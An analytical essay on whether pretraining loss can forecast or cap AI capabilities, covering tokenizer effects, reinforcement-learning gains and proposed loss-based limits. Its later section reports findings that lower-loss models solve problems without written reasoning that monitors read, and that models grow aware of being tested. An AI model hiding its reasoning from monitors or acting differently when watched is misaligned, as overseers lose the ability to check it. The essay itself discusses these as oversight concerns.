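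*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows an OpenAI chart that labels models' capabilities along a loss axis. It also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on that axis. The remark is fair, because OpenAI attached the labels to models whose abilities it already knew. The chart doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the label "cybersecurity expert" from a loss of 0.828.

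A drop in average loss doesn't identify which skill improved, partly because the average covers every token. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is a step that decides whether a proof works, and a model's probability of getting such a step right rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in OpenAI's data. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a proof with ten of them rises from almost zero to 35%. Slightly better guesses at variable names or punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount without making the model any better at proofs.

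A loss of 0.76 isn't established as a threshold for research mathematics in the way 2.2 was for GSM8K. Du and colleagues had many models at each loss and held the text and architecture fixed. OpenAI's figures describe one sequence of models, which probably differed in training data and later training as well as loss. Results also depend on the computation spent on each problem, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. An internal model produced it using about 10,000 agents, copies of the AI system that work on their own.

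### From a loss to a date

Even if new skills appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, developers need to know when a model will reach that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

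At the faster rate, the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four, both in early 2027. At the older rate, the same falls would take about 17 and 28 months. The earlier figures showed no sign of the change of pace. GPT-5.2 had a loss of 0.888 in December 2025, and extending the old trend from there would have predicted about 0.868 by November 2026. Reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's actual loss of 0.761 would have taken almost six years on that trend.

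The loss is easier to forecast within one run or one family of models. For a given design and data, it usually falls smoothly as computation increases, so a developer can estimate the final loss in advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The timing of progress depends instead on how much a company spends and how quickly its researchers find better methods. 日本時事新聞 reports that Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing.

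The measurements are also open to doubt, because the loss is an average per token and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage of 100 tokens add up to 91.3, an average of 0.913. If another tokenizer splits the passage into 95 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 91.3, but the average rises to 0.961.

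Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and so a higher loss per token. In the example, the change of tokenizer adds 0.048 to the loss, almost twice the total fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Part of the apparent plateau in those years could therefore come from the new tokenizer. The steep fall in 2026 is harder to explain this way, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is limited.

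Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the loss per token look lower, so a figure of 0.70 would mean different things at the two companies.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Pretraining loss does not reflect how a model changes after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree not to pass certain loss levels until they can monitor their models better. In a December 2026 reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it leaves out these later changes.

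*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, give the same capability scores for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
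| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores 12 points lower than o3. Faisal reports a similar pattern in three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

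Kaplan says that the loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The table is consistent with this. GPT-4.5 did not have the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, but it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as its lower loss would suggest. A falling loss is therefore a reason to expect a stronger model, but capability may also rise while the loss stays flat.

A developer who relied on the loss would have missed a major recent speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI's loss barely changed over this period, going from 0.909 in November 2023 to 0.893 in August 2025. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since reinforcement learning works best where checking is easy.

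Monitoring the loss does not reveal gains from reinforcement learning, whether the training creates new skills or draws out existing ones. Sampling many answers from the base model can reveal these gains in advance, but only if the model already has the skills.

### How much progress the loss misses

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is invisible to the loss. The analysis, from November 2026, uses 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. They have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text from after the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

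ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model has the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The ratio is 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would have continued with no improvement in loss.

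The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also addresses the objection that measuring loss on code favors recent models, which train on more code than older ones did. Using web text or a miscellaneous mix instead of code hardly changed the estimate. Restricting the sample to models from one laboratory could change it more, but the main estimate stayed within the resulting margins of error.

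Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is about 24 points a year, which is more than three times Ivanov's rate if Anthropic's version of the index uses a comparable scale. Those eleven months include the switch to reasoning models. All of Ivanov's models came after that switch, so the estimate measures steady improvement within an established method. The next new method could again produce a sudden gain that the average rate would not predict.

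An average over a general index is also a poor measure of sudden gains in particular skills. A model can improve by 6.9 points through small gains on every benchmark or by solving a single kind of problem for the first time.

### Forecasts that name a skill

Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 would be hard to prove wrong, because developers run large models through many tests and some score will probably jump between any two generations. A forecast that others can check has to specify a task, a level of performance, and the loss or date at which a model will reach it. Snell and colleagues' method produces forecasts of this kind. Pachocki comes closer to one in a prediction about pretraining, which gives a field and a date but no specific result. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki suggests that a series of fundamental advances in pretraining methods could come as early as 2027.

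Knowing only that something is likely to change is still of some use. A developer whose next model is about to enter a new range of loss can save checkpoints more often, run a wider set of tests and delay wider access until the results are in. But the loss curve would look the same before a jump in mathematics as before a jump in cyberattacks, so the developer can't tell from it which tests to add.

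A more specific forecast based on the loss concerns how well developers can monitor their models. OpenAI monitors many of its models by reading the reasoning they write out before an answer. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 which found that models with a lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. If both trends continue, tests of behaviour will become less trustworthy over the same range of loss in which Pachocki expects new skills, which would make a signal from inside the network more valuable.

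The pretraining loss is a fine-grained measure of behaviour, not of internal structure, because OpenAI computes it from the probabilities that a model outputs. The measures that Kaplan prefers aren't internal either. Faisal lists them as a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A laboratory could publish all of these without showing that a change in internal structure preceded a frontier capability. Howe's alarm is the most strictly tested internal signal, but it comes from networks with one or two layers.

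A single large run could supply some of the missing evidence, because one model learns many skills. Before training starts, a developer could choose a warning rule, such as a probe beating its control task by a set margin, and then apply it to several hundred tasks at every checkpoint. The developer could then measure lead times on the tasks the model eventually learns and the false alarm rate on those it never learns. Skills in the same run aren't independent, since a change in the learning rate affects all of them at once, so several hundred tasks would provide much less evidence than several hundred runs. The rule would also cover only skills that already had a test.
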